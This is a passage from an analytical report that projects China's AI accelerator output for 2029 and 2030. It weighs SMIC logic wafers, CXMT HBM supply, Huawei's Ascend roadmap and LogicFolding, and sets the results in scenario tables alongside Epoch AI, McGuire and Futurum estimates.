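Huawei could get more compute from the same memory by designing chips with more logic per gigabyte. The 96 GB version of the 950DT has 0.505 H100e, or 5.3 H100e per terabyte. For the Ascend 980, due in 2029, Epoch AI guesses eight times the 950's performance and 384 GB of memory, or 10.5 H100e per terabyte. Each gigabyte would then need twice as much logic, so SMIC's wafers would become the limit at half the memory supply that they would with the 950DT.

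Using LPDDR would make SMIC the limit even sooner. The 950PR already uses LPDDR. It has the same compute dies as the 950DT but reads memory at 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the PR has to perform about 625 8-bit operations for each byte it reads, compared with 250 for the DT. The PR is therefore much better suited to prefill, the stage in which a language model processes a prompt and the chip can reuse data many times, than to decoding, in which the model writes its answer piece by piece.

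Another 10,000 logic wafers a month would supply about 2.4 million 950PRs a year, or 1.2 million H100e. That is more than Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's Chinese HBM in 2028. The chips' memory would take roughly 30,000 ordinary DRAM wafers a month, about 6 per cent of the capacity that Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have in 2028. Memory therefore limits total output in H100e only as long as Huawei wants fast memory in most of its chips. Its published roadmap suggests that it does, since Epoch AI finds no sign of further LPDDR chips through 2029. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models. A projection should count LPDDR chips separately, because their H100e are less useful for many tasks.

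Smuggling in enough HBM would probably also make logic the limit on output instead of memory. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 11 million H100e in 2028 if it smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply, an amount Epoch AI considers implausible. At 10 H100e per wafer, those chips would need about 92,000 logic wafers a month, more than SMIC's expected capacity at the end of 2027.

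### Whether packaging could become the limit

Packaging is the most obvious candidate to replace memory as the limit on output. Epoch AI does not model packaging capacity separately, and it notes that its estimates would become upper limits if packaging or logic ran short before memory.

China can probably expand packaging more easily than production of HBM or advanced logic. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to find packaging easier than making the memory dies, because packaging firms face fewer export controls. But JCET and Tongfu are also preparing to stack HBM for CXMT, which may compete with their other packaging work for staff and equipment.

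Packaging also adds a delay. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes six months to process a wafer of Ascend dies and that packaging and module assembly take two more months. At TSMC, a comparable wafer takes 90 to 100 days, and advanced packaging takes another 30 to 60. If the eight-month estimate is right, accelerators finished in 2030 will come from logic wafers started between about May 2029 and April 2030.

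JP Morgan is also more pessimistic about logic. It expects Huawei to get the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm² from Chinese factories in 2026. At 0.26 defects per cm², the wafers needed for those dies could supply about 1.3 million finished Ascend 950s, more than the 1.07 million Epoch AI expects. Converting by area alone gives only about 720,000, but that ignores the better yields of the 950's smaller dies. So even on JP Morgan's estimate, logic wouldn't be the limit in 2026.

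### The Ascend roadmap

Huawei plans a doubling with the Ascend 960 and another with the 970, for a fourfold gain over the 950 by late 2028. Moving to N+4 would increase density by only about 20 per cent, so Epoch AI concludes that most of the gain has to come from larger dies, more dies per package, or both.

The table shows how much silicon this would take if throughput rose only with transistor density and area. It assumes dies of 400 mm² and 0.26 defects per cm² on both processes. The figures for the 980 assume N+4 and depend on Epoch AI's guess about its performance.

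| Chip | Due | Performance (950 = 1) | Process | Compute silicon (mm²) | Chips per wafer before packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 1 | N+3 | 800 | 25 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 2 | N+3 | 1,600 | 12.5 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | N+4 | 2,630 | 7.6 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 8 | N+4 | 5,270 | 3.8 |

Huawei can therefore build a better chip without a denser process, but each chip uses more of a wafer. A wafer produces half as many 960s as 950s, with the same total compute. A forecaster who keeps the 950's unit numbers and doubles performance with each generation also doubles the number of wafers needed, perhaps unknowingly. A million finished 950s need about 4,200 wafers a month for a year, while a million 970s would need almost 14,000.

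Larger packages also fail more often. The 950DT has two compute dies and four HBM stacks, and its assumed package yield of 80 per cent implies that each of these six parts survives assembly about 96 per cent of the time. If the 970 had seven compute dies and eight HBM stacks, the same survival rate per part would give a package yield of only about 57 per cent. A wafer of 970s would then provide 8.8 H100e in finished chips, compared with about 10 for the 950, even though the 970 uses a denser process. The survival rate per part would have to rise above 97 per cent for the 970 to provide more H100e per wafer than the 950.

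The 980 would be harder still, because its compute dies alone would cover more area than TSMC's largest 2026 packages, which also hold memory. Huawei will probably also need better circuits or higher clock speeds to achieve another doubling.

### How LogicFolding works

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic vertically, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Designers split a circuit between two pieces of silicon, which the factory joins face to face by hybrid bonding. The factory polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat, aligns their tiny copper pads, and presses and heats the pieces until the copper fuses.

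HBM makers usually join memory dies with small solder bumps, which are too large and too far apart for splitting a fast logic circuit between stacked dies. Copper pads can sit much closer together, so Ahmad and Wagner compare the bond between them to an extra layer of wiring. A signal that would have crossed the chip along a long wire can take a short vertical path. This saves time and energy and requires fewer buffers, the small circuits that boost a signal along a long wire.

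A Huawei research paper named the company's 2026 Kirin phone processor as the first chip to use LogicFolding, according to *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026). The chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in October in the most expensive Mate 90 phones. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) calls it the first mass-produced phone chip to fully integrate the technique.

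*Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes a teardown that found mostly cache and input/output circuits on the chip's lower die. Huawei's partners can therefore bond two dies in a commercial product, but the chip contains little of the logic-on-logic stacking that an accelerator would need.

Besides the gain in density, Huawei reports that its fastest processor core uses 41 per cent less power and has a 13 per cent higher peak clock speed. Epoch AI points out that these two gains do not occur together. Huawei measured the power saving by comparing the new core at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 V with the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 V, but measured the clock gain at 1.1 V. Power is roughly proportional to frequency times voltage squared, so the lower settings alone would cut power by 39 per cent. The new design's main benefit is that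 the core performs as well as its predecessor at those settings.

The gain could be larger for AI work. IT之家 cites Huawei's claim that the chip's AI processor uses 66 per cent less power for the same performance. It also quotes a chip analyst who thinks the yield of finished packages may still be low, because Huawei uses the chip only in its top models.

### Why density per footprint is a different measure

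Huawei calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in all layers by the package area they cover. This figure is useful for a phone, where space is scarce, but it does not measure how much logic a factory gets from a wafer. Two stacked layers, each with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, have a combined density of 200 million by Huawei's measure, but they use twice as much silicon as one layer.

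Other companies' stacked chips also look much denser by this measure. Ahmad and Wagner apply it to AMD's MI450X accelerator, which has a 2 nm die on top of a 3 nm one, and get 460 MTr/mm². For Huawei's roadmap, they get 215 MTr/mm² in 2030 and 295 in 2031. Those figures are 292 and 400 on Huawei's own scale, which runs about 1.36 times higher.

Huawei's claim that it will match the density of a 1.4 nm process rests on the 2031 target. Two full layers would reach about 310 MTr/mm² at the density Huawei gives for its 2025 Kirin, about 377 with N+4 and about 447 with N+5. Huawei therefore needs N+5, a third layer or much denser layouts to reach 400. Even then, Epoch AI expects the result to be less efficient and more expensive than a real 1.4 nm process.

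### Folding an accelerator

The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. An accelerator is much harder to stack than a phone chip because it uses hundreds of watts instead of about ten, and one layer has to release its heat through the other. Its dies are also larger, so each is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if a factory bonded dies without testing them first, about half of the stacks with two Kirin-sized dies would work, compared with only about 1 per cent of those with two 800 mm² dies.

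For 400 mm² dies, the result depends strongly on the bonding method. If 35 per cent of dies work and the factory bonds whole wafers together, good dies are often paired with bad ones, so only about 12 per cent of the stacks work. Two wafers then provide 18 working stacks, containing 36 good dies, instead of the 100 good dies they would provide unstacked. Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mainly on whole-wafer bonding.

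Bonding individual dies after testing avoids most of that loss but requires slower and more precise assembly. If an Ascend gained the same 13 per cent in clock speed as the Kirin, stacked and unstacked chips would provide equal compute per wafer when about 88 per cent of the bonds succeeded. LogicFolding can therefore make each chip much more powerful, but is unlikely to add much to the total compute from a given number of wafers.

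China has fairly good access to the equipment for bonding and stacking wafers. Epoch AI finds no US export controls on the machines that align and bond wafers. Stacks of three or more layers also need vertical connections through the silicon, and controls do cover some of the tools for making those. The flash-memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in volume, but memory runs cooler and tolerates defects better than logic. If production takes eight months, a chip introduced during 2030 would add little to that year's output anyway.

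### When logic wafers would become the limit

Whether memory limits output in 2029 and 2030 depends on how many logic wafers' worth of chips CXMT's HBM could supply. This example assumes that CXMT's HBM capacity grows steadily from 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 to 300,000 at the end of 2030. With the five-month delay, chips finished in 2029 would use HBM from about 1.3 million wafers, and chips finished in 2030 from about 2.3 million.

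The table shows how many logic wafers a month are needed to use all that memory, at SMIC's estimated current yield. "Leaner chips" have twice as much compute per gigabyte of memory as the 96 GB Ascend 950DT, the ratio Epoch AI guesses for the 980.

| Overall HBM yield | 2029, like the 950DT | 2029, leaner chips | 2030, like the 950DT | 2030, leaner chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15,000 | 30,000 | 26,000 | 53,000 |
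| 50% | 30,000 | 61,000 | 53,000 | 106,000 |
| 70% | 43,000 | 85,000 | 74,000 | 148,000 |

If SMIC's capacity keeps growing by a third a year and Ascend chips take eight months to make, SMIC would start an average of about 102,000 advanced wafers a month for chips finished in 2029 and 136,000 for those finished in 2030. If half of these wafers go to accelerators and the rest to phone chips and other processors, accelerators would get 51,000 a month for 2029 and 68,000 for 2030.

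In 2029, logic would then limit output only if CXMT doubled its HBM yield to about 50 per cent and Huawei also moved to leaner chips. Even with both changes, logic might not be the limit, because the accelerators would need about 43,000 logic wafers instead of 61,000 if 50 per cent of SMIC's 400 mm² dies worked rather than 35 per cent. In 2030, with the same HBM yield and leaner chips, logic would limit output even after that improvement, because the accelerators would need about 74,000 wafers. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, with 12 to 18 million H100e, would take 100,000 to 150,000 wafers a month at 10 H100e per wafer.

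Logic would replace memory as the limit sooner if SMIC started from a lower base. If China produced only 20,000 advanced wafers a month in early 2026, as Nikkei Asia's sources said, the same growth would leave about 22,000 a month for accelerators in 2029. Logic could then be the limit if HBM yields were 50 per cent, or at today's yields if each chip used less HBM. If CXMT's HBM expansion ran a year late, the 2029 columns would apply to 2030, and memory would remain the limit in most cases.

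Memory is therefore the more likely limit in 2029, with perhaps a one-in-five chance that logic is tighter. For 2030, the odds are close to even. If logic wafers do run short, SMIC's yields and how fast it equips new production lines would probably matter more than the supply of scanners, as long as ASML services its machines.

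## Projecting accelerator output in 2029 and 2030

Huawei can already sell more accelerators than it can make. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company has admitted supply cannot keep up. A projection for 2029 and 2030 can therefore focus on how much Chinese factories can produce.

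The projection below covers accelerators from every Chinese designer, as long as both the compute dies and the HBM come from Chinese factories. It excludes accelerators that use smuggled memory or slower LPDDR memory, which would add to the total.

### The base case

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator wafers per month | 40,000 | Half of the 80,000 advanced wafers that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to reach in 2027 |
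| Dies per wafer | 143 | Dies of 400 mm² on N+3 |
| Die yield | 35% | 0.26 defects per cm² |
| Dies per chip | 2 | Ascend 950 |
| Package yield | 85% | Slightly above the 80% that Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips |
| H100e per chip | 0.505 | Ascend 950, FP8 |

These inputs give:

143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 × 0.85 × 0.505 = 10.74 H100e per wafer

10.74 × 40,000 × 12 = about 5.2 million H100e per year

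Huawei will be selling newer chips than the 950 by then. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the Ascend 960DT and the third for the 960PR. The calculation assumes only that a square millimetre of N+3 silicon does as much arithmetic in 2029 as it does in the 950, so a bigger chip does not raise the total.

Memory sets a second limit. If CXMT expands as assumed earlier, chips finished in 2029 can use HBM from about 1.3 million wafers, and chips finished in 2030 from about 2.3 million. At an overall HBM yield of 50 per cent, each wafer provides enough memory for about 3.0 H100e of chips like the 96 GB version of the Ascend 950DT. This limits output to 3.9 million H100e in 2029 and 6.9 million in 2030.

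Actual output is the lower of the two limits. In the base case, China would make 3.9 million H100e in 2029, limited by memory, and 5.2 million in 2030, limited by logic.

An HBM yield of 50 per cent is about twice today's, but market conditions may help CXMT reach it. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects memory supply and demand to balance in mid to late 2028, according to RYT9's *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น*. Ordinary memory would then probably earn less, giving CXMT a stronger reason to move engineers and wafers to HBM.

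The 2029 memory limit of 3.9 million H100e may still be too high. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about a million H100e from Huawei in 2028. That rises to only about 2.4 million in 2029 after adding the CXMT memory that goes to other designers and adjusting for growth in HBM wafers. The other 1.5 million or so depends on better yields or on chips that need less memory.

### Five scenarios

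The scenarios keep the base case's package yield, dies per chip and memory supply, and change the inputs that depend on SMIC.

In the low-yield scenario, SMIC stays on N+3 and only a fifth of the 400 mm² dies work. This is close to the view of TechInsights, which considers N+3 unsuitable for large data-centre chips. The mature N+3 scenario assumes the same process, but die yield reaches 50 per cent for chips finished in 2029 and 60 per cent for those finished in 2030.

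The N+4 scenario moves all accelerator wafers to the process that Ahmad and Wagner extrapolate, with 178 dies of 329 mm² on each wafer. It assumes 0.26 defects per cm² for 2029 chips and 0.20 for 2030 chips. The scenario is optimistic for 2029 because Ascend chips probably take eight months to make, so most of the wafers would have to enter production in 2028, when N+4 might only just have reached phones.

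In the next scenario, Chinese immersion scanners and the other tools needed for new lines arrive on schedule, and N+4 wafers for accelerators rise to 75,000 a month for 2030. The early-EUV scenario assumes that ten Chinese EUV machines are working by January 2030 and process 11,000 wafers a month, each with 50 per cent more compute than an ordinary N+4 wafer. Only the wafers started between January and April would become finished chips that year.

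| Scenario | Accelerator wafers per month, 2029 / 2030 | Die yield, 2029 / 2030 | H100e per wafer, 2029 / 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-yield N+3 | 40,000 / 50,000 | 20% / 20% | 6.1 / 6.1 |
| Mature N+3 | 40,000 / 50,000 | 50% / 60% | 15.3 / 18.4 |
| N+4 in volume | 40,000 / 50,000 | 43% / 52% | 16.2 / 19.8 |
| N+4 with domestic scanners | 50,000 / 75,000 | 43% / 52% | 16.2 / 19.8 |
| Early EUV | 40,000 / 50,000 | 43% / 52% | 16.2 / 19.8 (29.7 for 44,000 EUV wafers) |

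The next table gives the results in millions of H100e. The "leaner chips" columns assume twice as much compute per gigabyte of HBM, the ratio Epoch AI guesses for the Ascend 980. This doubles the memory limit to 7.8 million H100e in 2029 and 13.9 million in 2030.

| Scenario | 2029, logic only | 2029, with memory limit | 2029, leaner chips | 2030, logic only | 2030, with memory limit | 2030, leaner chips |
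|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-yield N+3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Mature N+3 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| N+4 in volume | 7.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 11.9 |
| N+4 with domestic scanners | 9.7 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| Early EUV | 7.8 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 6.9 | 12.3 |

With chips like the 950DT, memory limits the four better scenarios to the same output. China would make 6.9 million H100e in 2030 whether it had N+4, 25,000 extra wafers a month or an EUV machine. If the HBM yield stayed at 25 per cent, memory would limit all five scenarios, including the low-yield one, to 2.0 million H100e in 2029 and 3.5 million in 2030.

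SMIC would have good dies left over in most of these cases. Huawei could combine them with LPDDR, as it does in the 950PR and perhaps in the newly announced 960PR, or SMIC could use the wafers for phone chips. In the mature N+3 scenario for 2029, the spare dies would be enough for LPDDR-based accelerators totaling about 3.5 million H100e.

The scenarios differ again if chips have less memory per unit of compute, but Huawei's latest design has more. The Ascend 960DT will have 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It has three times the memory of the 96 GB 950DT and about twice the compute. If chips in 2029 and 2030 had the 960DT's ratio of memory to compute, the memory limit on output would fall by a third, to 2.6 million H100e in 2029 and 4.6 million in 2030.

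### If ASML stops servicing its machines

This variant assumes that servicing of China's ASML scanners ends in mid-2027 and that the fleet then loses 30 per cent of its capacity each year, leaving the equivalent of 103 scanners by mid-2030. It also assumes that worn machines raise the defect density of logic wafers by 30 per cent and reduce the HBM yield from 50 to 44 per cent.

The remaining scanners could still handle the planned wafers in 2029. By 2030, CXMT would need to make about a million memory wafers a month if 300,000 HBM wafers were 30 per cent of its production. Processing those and 100,000 advanced logic wafers, half of them for accelerators, would take about 135 scanners at the standard rate. There would be too few scanners for this, and if logic and memory shared the shortage equally, each would lose about a quarter of its wafers.

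| Scenario without servicing | 2029 | 2029, leaner chips | 2030 | 2030, leaner chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-yield N+3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Mature N+3 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| N+4 in volume | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| N+4 with domestic scanners | 3.4 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| Early EUV | 3.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

The loss in 2030 is about a third in most scenarios and more than half in the low-yield scenario. In the other scenarios, memory remains the tighter limit because CXMT depends on the same kind of scanner as SMIC. This is also the only case in which Chinese scanners raise output despite the memory limit, since they can print memory wafers as well as logic.

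The result depends heavily on how quickly the machines deteriorate. If the fleet lost only 10 per cent of its capacity a year, it could still process all the planned wafers, and only yields would fall. At 50 per cent a year, memory would limit output in 2030 to about 1.7 million H100e.

### Changing one input at a time

The scenarios change several inputs together, which makes it hard to see how much each one contributes. The next table changes one input at a time from the base case. Results are again in millions of H100e, and the base-case values are 5.2 million without a memory limit, 3.9 million in 2029 and 5.2 million in 2030.

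| Input | Range | No memory limit | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 20–60% | 2.9–8.8 | 2.9–3.9 | 2.9–6.9 |
| Share of advanced wafers for AI | 25–75% | 2.6–7.7 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.6–6.9 |
| Advanced wafers per month | 59,000–136,000 | 3.8–8.8 | 2.8–3.9 | 3.8–6.9 |
| Transistor density | N+2 to N+4 | 4.1–6.4 | 3.9 | 4.1–6.4 |
| HBM yield | 25–70% | 5.2 | 2.0–5.2 | 3.5–5.2 |
| Chip design | 3.5–10.5 H100e per terabyte of HBM | 5.2 | 2.6–5.2 | 4.6–5.2 |

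Both ends of the range for advanced wafers are based on growth of a third a year, but from different starting points. The low end starts from the 20,000 wafers a month that Nikkei Asia reported as an upper bound for early 2026, and the high end starts from the estimates of Patel and colleagues. The same method gives a range of 44,000 to 102,000 wafers a month for 2029.

In 2029, HBM yield has the largest effect on projected output, followed by the amount of compute designers pair with each gigabyte of HBM. Transistor density has no effect. In 2030, the share of wafers used for AI and the die yield matter most, followed by the number of wafers and then, some way behind, density. HBM still matters because it caps output at 6.9 million, however much logic improves. If CXMT's expansion ran a year late, that cap would drop to 3.9 million and memory would again limit output.

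The table omits package yield because it affects output whether compute dies or memory are scarce. A failed package wastes both, so a fall in yield from 85 to 70 per cent would cut output by about 18 per cent in either case. Better circuit design can also raise both limits if it gets more arithmetic from the same silicon and memory. Huawei has doubled the planned 4-bit performance of the 960PR, according to Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, but that alone does not raise the total in H100e, which counts 8-bit operations.

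The share of wafers used for AI chips has a similar effect on accelerator output to yield, but gets less attention. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. China's total accelerator output falls when this capacity is used for phone chips, server processors and network chips, but not when AI chip designers compete for it, because they all make accelerators.

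Phones probably need less of SMIC's capacity than many people assume. At the size and yield assumed earlier, the Kirin chips that Huawei has sold since 2023 would have taken about 9,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC still makes phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, and they believe that Huawei gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. If TSMC stopped making these chips, SMIC would have to make them, and the share of its capacity left for accelerators could fall even if its technology didn't change.

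### Density, yield and machine numbers

A denser process adds little to output in these scenarios, although news about Chinese chipmaking tends to present it as the main measure of progress. Moving from N+3 to N+4 at a constant die yield of 35 per cent raises output by 24 per cent. If the defect density stays constant instead, the smaller dies yield better and output rises by 51 per cent, with about half of that gain coming from yield. If N+4 starts with a defect density about 45 per cent higher than N+3's, the whole gain disappears.

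By 2030, the alternative to N+4 is an N+3 process that has had several years to mature. In the 2030 scenarios, N+4 supplies only about 7 per cent more compute per wafer than mature N+3. Improving N+3's die yield from 20 to 60 per cent triples the compute from each wafer. The additional lines in the domestic-scanner scenario raise logic capacity by 50 per cent.

These results favour copying N+3 over replacing it with N+4. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong's group at the government's direction. Nikkei Asia's account is less definite and describes a joint effort. A second company with the same process could increase wafer output without waiting for N+4.

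Yield and wafer numbers still depend on lithography, but also on etching tools, inspection equipment and trained engineers. An announcement that SMIC has reached "5 nm" gives no information about any of these. A forecaster could reasonably respond by raising the 2030 logic limit by 10 per cent and leaving the 2029 limit unchanged.

Denser chips have advantages that a count of H100e leaves out. N+4 chips would probably use less power for the same work, and Huawei could fit more compute into each package. Both would make large systems cheaper to run and easier to build. Huawei might therefore move to N+4 even if the total compute from SMIC's wafers barely increased.

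A reasonable central estimate is about 3 million H100e in 2029 and 6 million in 2030. The 2029 figure is below the base case because Epoch AI's numbers for 2028 suggest a tighter memory limit. The 2030 figure is above the base case because N+3 should yield better by then. Plausible ranges are 2 to 6 million for 2029 and 3 to 12 million for 2030, assuming that ASML keeps servicing its machines. These ranges are judgements, since nobody has enough data to calculate them.

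### Epoch AI's 12 to 18 million

Epoch AI, which gives the most explicit published figure for 2030, calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year under optimistic assumptions about memory. That is two to three times the central estimate for all of China. Epoch AI presents its figure as one scenario and describes the calculation as far rougher than its estimates for earlier years.

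Most of the difference comes from the amount of HBM. Epoch AI assumes China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. That is 600,000 HBM wafers a month, compared with 300,000 in the base case. If HBM capacity grew at a constant rate from about 33,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to Epoch AI's level, chips finished in 2030 would use about 3.8 million HBM wafers, compared with 2.3 million in the base case.

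The rest comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980 in 2030, which corresponds to the leaner chips in the scenarios.

With both changes, the memory limit for China rises from 6.9 million H100e to about 23 million. If Huawei received 65 per cent of the memory, the share Epoch AI assumes for 2028, it could make about 15 million H100e, in the middle of the published range. The two projections therefore agree about as well as such rough calculations can when both assume the same memory supply and chip.

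Epoch AI does not check whether SMIC could supply enough logic. Mature N+3 yields would reduce Huawei's own needs to 54,000–81,000 wafers a month, but other designers would want wafers too. Reaching 12 to 18 million therefore requires success with both memory and logic yields, but not N+4.

### Other estimates of Chinese output

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) starts from numbers of chips instead of wafers. In its median case, Huawei makes 2 million Ascend 950s in 2027, and in a deliberately aggressive case it makes 4 million. These are equivalent to 1 million and 2 million H100e, or about 1 and 2 per cent of the output McGuire expects from Nvidia that year.

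Four million 950DTs would need 16 million HBM stacks even without packaging losses, roughly three times what CXMT could supply for 2027 at its present yield. The aggressive case therefore requires a lot of LPDDR or smuggled HBM, or much faster improvement at CXMT. McGuire chose high assumptions to show that Huawei would remain far behind even if they held, so the case works better as an upper bound than as a forecast.

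McGuire also considered the effect of the United States exporting 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026. The H200 has the same arithmetic throughput as the H100, so the shipment would equal 3 million H100e. McGuire expected the shipment to exceed China's own production until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If output in the aggressive case continued to grow by 2 million Ascend 950s a year, China would reach 3 million H100e in 2028 and 4 million in 2029. The central estimate of 3 million for 2029 fits the later of McGuire's two dates.

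SemiAnalysis has published higher estimates of how many chips SMIC's logic production could support. Patel and colleagues thought 5 million 910Cs were possible in 2026 with enough memory, which would require 10 million dies of 665 mm². At 21 good dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 40,000 wafers a month before packaging losses, the same as in the base case. Those wafers would produce about 4 million H100e, compared with 5.2 million in the base case, because the 910C's larger dies yield less compute per wafer.

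Some published figures cannot be right as stated. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 SMIC wafers a month are enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size, including defective ones. 3DTested's figure of several million chips a year is more plausible. 3DTested also repeats a forecast that half of SMIC's output will produce over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026, at a yield below 50 per cent. Half of 60,000 wafers a month would hold 7.2 million dies in a quarter, so the forecast would require a yield of about 70 per cent.

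In the later and more optimistic of its two analyses, TechInsights considers what would happen if SMIC doubled its wafer capacity. This is closer to the scenario of mature N+3 with more wafers than to the low-yield scenario, and it does not depend on SMIC reaching N+4.

### The case for an early catch-up

The research firm Futurum is far more optimistic. Its *Escape Velocity* (2026) predicts that SMIC will achieve production yields on a 5 nm-class process by the end of 2027 and that CXMT will make HBM4 by 2028. US controls would then stop limiting Chinese AI, even if China still had no EUV machines.

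In terms of the scenarios, Futurum's forecast means that N+4 reaches volume production a year or two early and memory production expands much faster. At 40,000 wafers a month, the N+4 scenario supplies 7.8 million H100e a year if memory is not a limit, about 8 per cent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Even if Futurum is right about the process, China would still have far less new compute than Nvidia's customers.

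Futurum measures success by the performance of individual chips. It expects Chinese chips to come within one generation of the Nvidia hardware already installed, which it thinks is enough for running AI models cheaply, but not to match Nvidia's Blackwell generation. China could make chips this good and still have a severe shortage of them, because the performance of one chip is a poor guide to how many a country can make.

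The evidence for rapid growth is also weaker than it looks. Futurum reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI silicon rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, but much of that growth came from TSMC dies and foreign HBM, which Huawei cannot count on in 2029. The late-2025 figure also fits poorly with Huawei's own expectations, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts at about $12 billion in AI processor revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. If Futurum's figure covers the same products, average quarterly revenue in 2026 would have to be more than a third below its late-2025 level.

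Futurum says a broad cutoff of immersion scanners, resist chemicals and ion-implantation tools could push its date past 2030. In May 2026 it considered this unlikely because the necessary political coalition did not exist, but that was before Congress came close to passing the MATCH Act.

A longer forecast suggests a slower catch-up. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports that China is expected to be 66 per cent self-sufficient in advanced processes by 2035. About a third of its needs would still come from elsewhere five years after this projection ends in 2030.

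### Checks against money and official targets

Revenue offers a rough check on the central estimate. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion for 2026, divided by the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects it to make, is about $13,600 per H100e. Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China's AI chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030. At the same price, that would buy 4.9 million H100e.

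This is close to the base case, but partly by coincidence. The price per unit of compute usually falls, and if it does, the same money would buy more compute. The market figure may also include imported chips, and Huawei receives some of its revenue in a different year from when it makes the chips. Still, 17.8 million H100e, the logic limit in the domestic-scanner scenario, would fit into a $67 billion market only if the price fell to about $3,800 per H100e.

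China's official targets are hard to reconcile with one another. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030. This is 5 million H100e if the ministry counts 8-bit operations, or 10 million if it counts 16-bit operations. The target covers all capacity installed by then, including older Nvidia chips, so China could meet it with one or two years of production at the central estimate for 2030.

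The wafer target is much more ambitious than the computing target. If China reached 600,000 advanced wafers a month and gave half to accelerators, it could make about 39 million H100e a year at the base case's yield. That is four to eight times the computing target for the entire installed stock. Either most of the wafers are meant for other chips, or the officials who set the computing target do not expect the factories to reach 600,000.

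### The comparison with Nvidia

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. The table uses that figure throughout because Epoch AI gives no estimate for 2030. Nvidia will probably make more by then, so the percentages for the later years are likely too high.

| Estimate | Covers | Year | Millions of H100e | Share of Nvidia's 2028 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | Huawei | 2027 | 1 | 1% |
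| McGuire, aggressive | Huawei | 2027 | 2 | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Huawei | 2028 | about 1 | 1% |
| Central estimate | China | 2029 | 3 | 3% |
| Central estimate | China | 2030 | 6 | 6% |
| Epoch AI, optimistic memory supply | Huawei | 2030 | 12–18 | 12–18% |

China's output is at most 18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output under any combination of inputs in the five scenarios, even without a memory limit. Meeting the official target of 600,000 wafers would raise the share to about 39 per cent, but would require several times as much HBM as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes for chips like the 950DT.

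Huawei's gap with Nvidia is smaller in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a language model. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM in 2028 will have as much bandwidth as 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's total, compared with about 1 per cent for arithmetic. Chips with plenty of fast memory, like the 960DT, improve China's position on this measure but lower its total in H100e. A projection of China's capacity to serve AI models should therefore report bandwidth as well as H100e.

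## Converting accelerator output into training runs

Unlike serving users, training a model depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) reaches this conclusion after simulating about 10,000 model designs on Ascend chips. H100e is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating training FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

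The largest run that a country's chips allow depends on five quantities:

Training FLOP = chips available × share in one cluster × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

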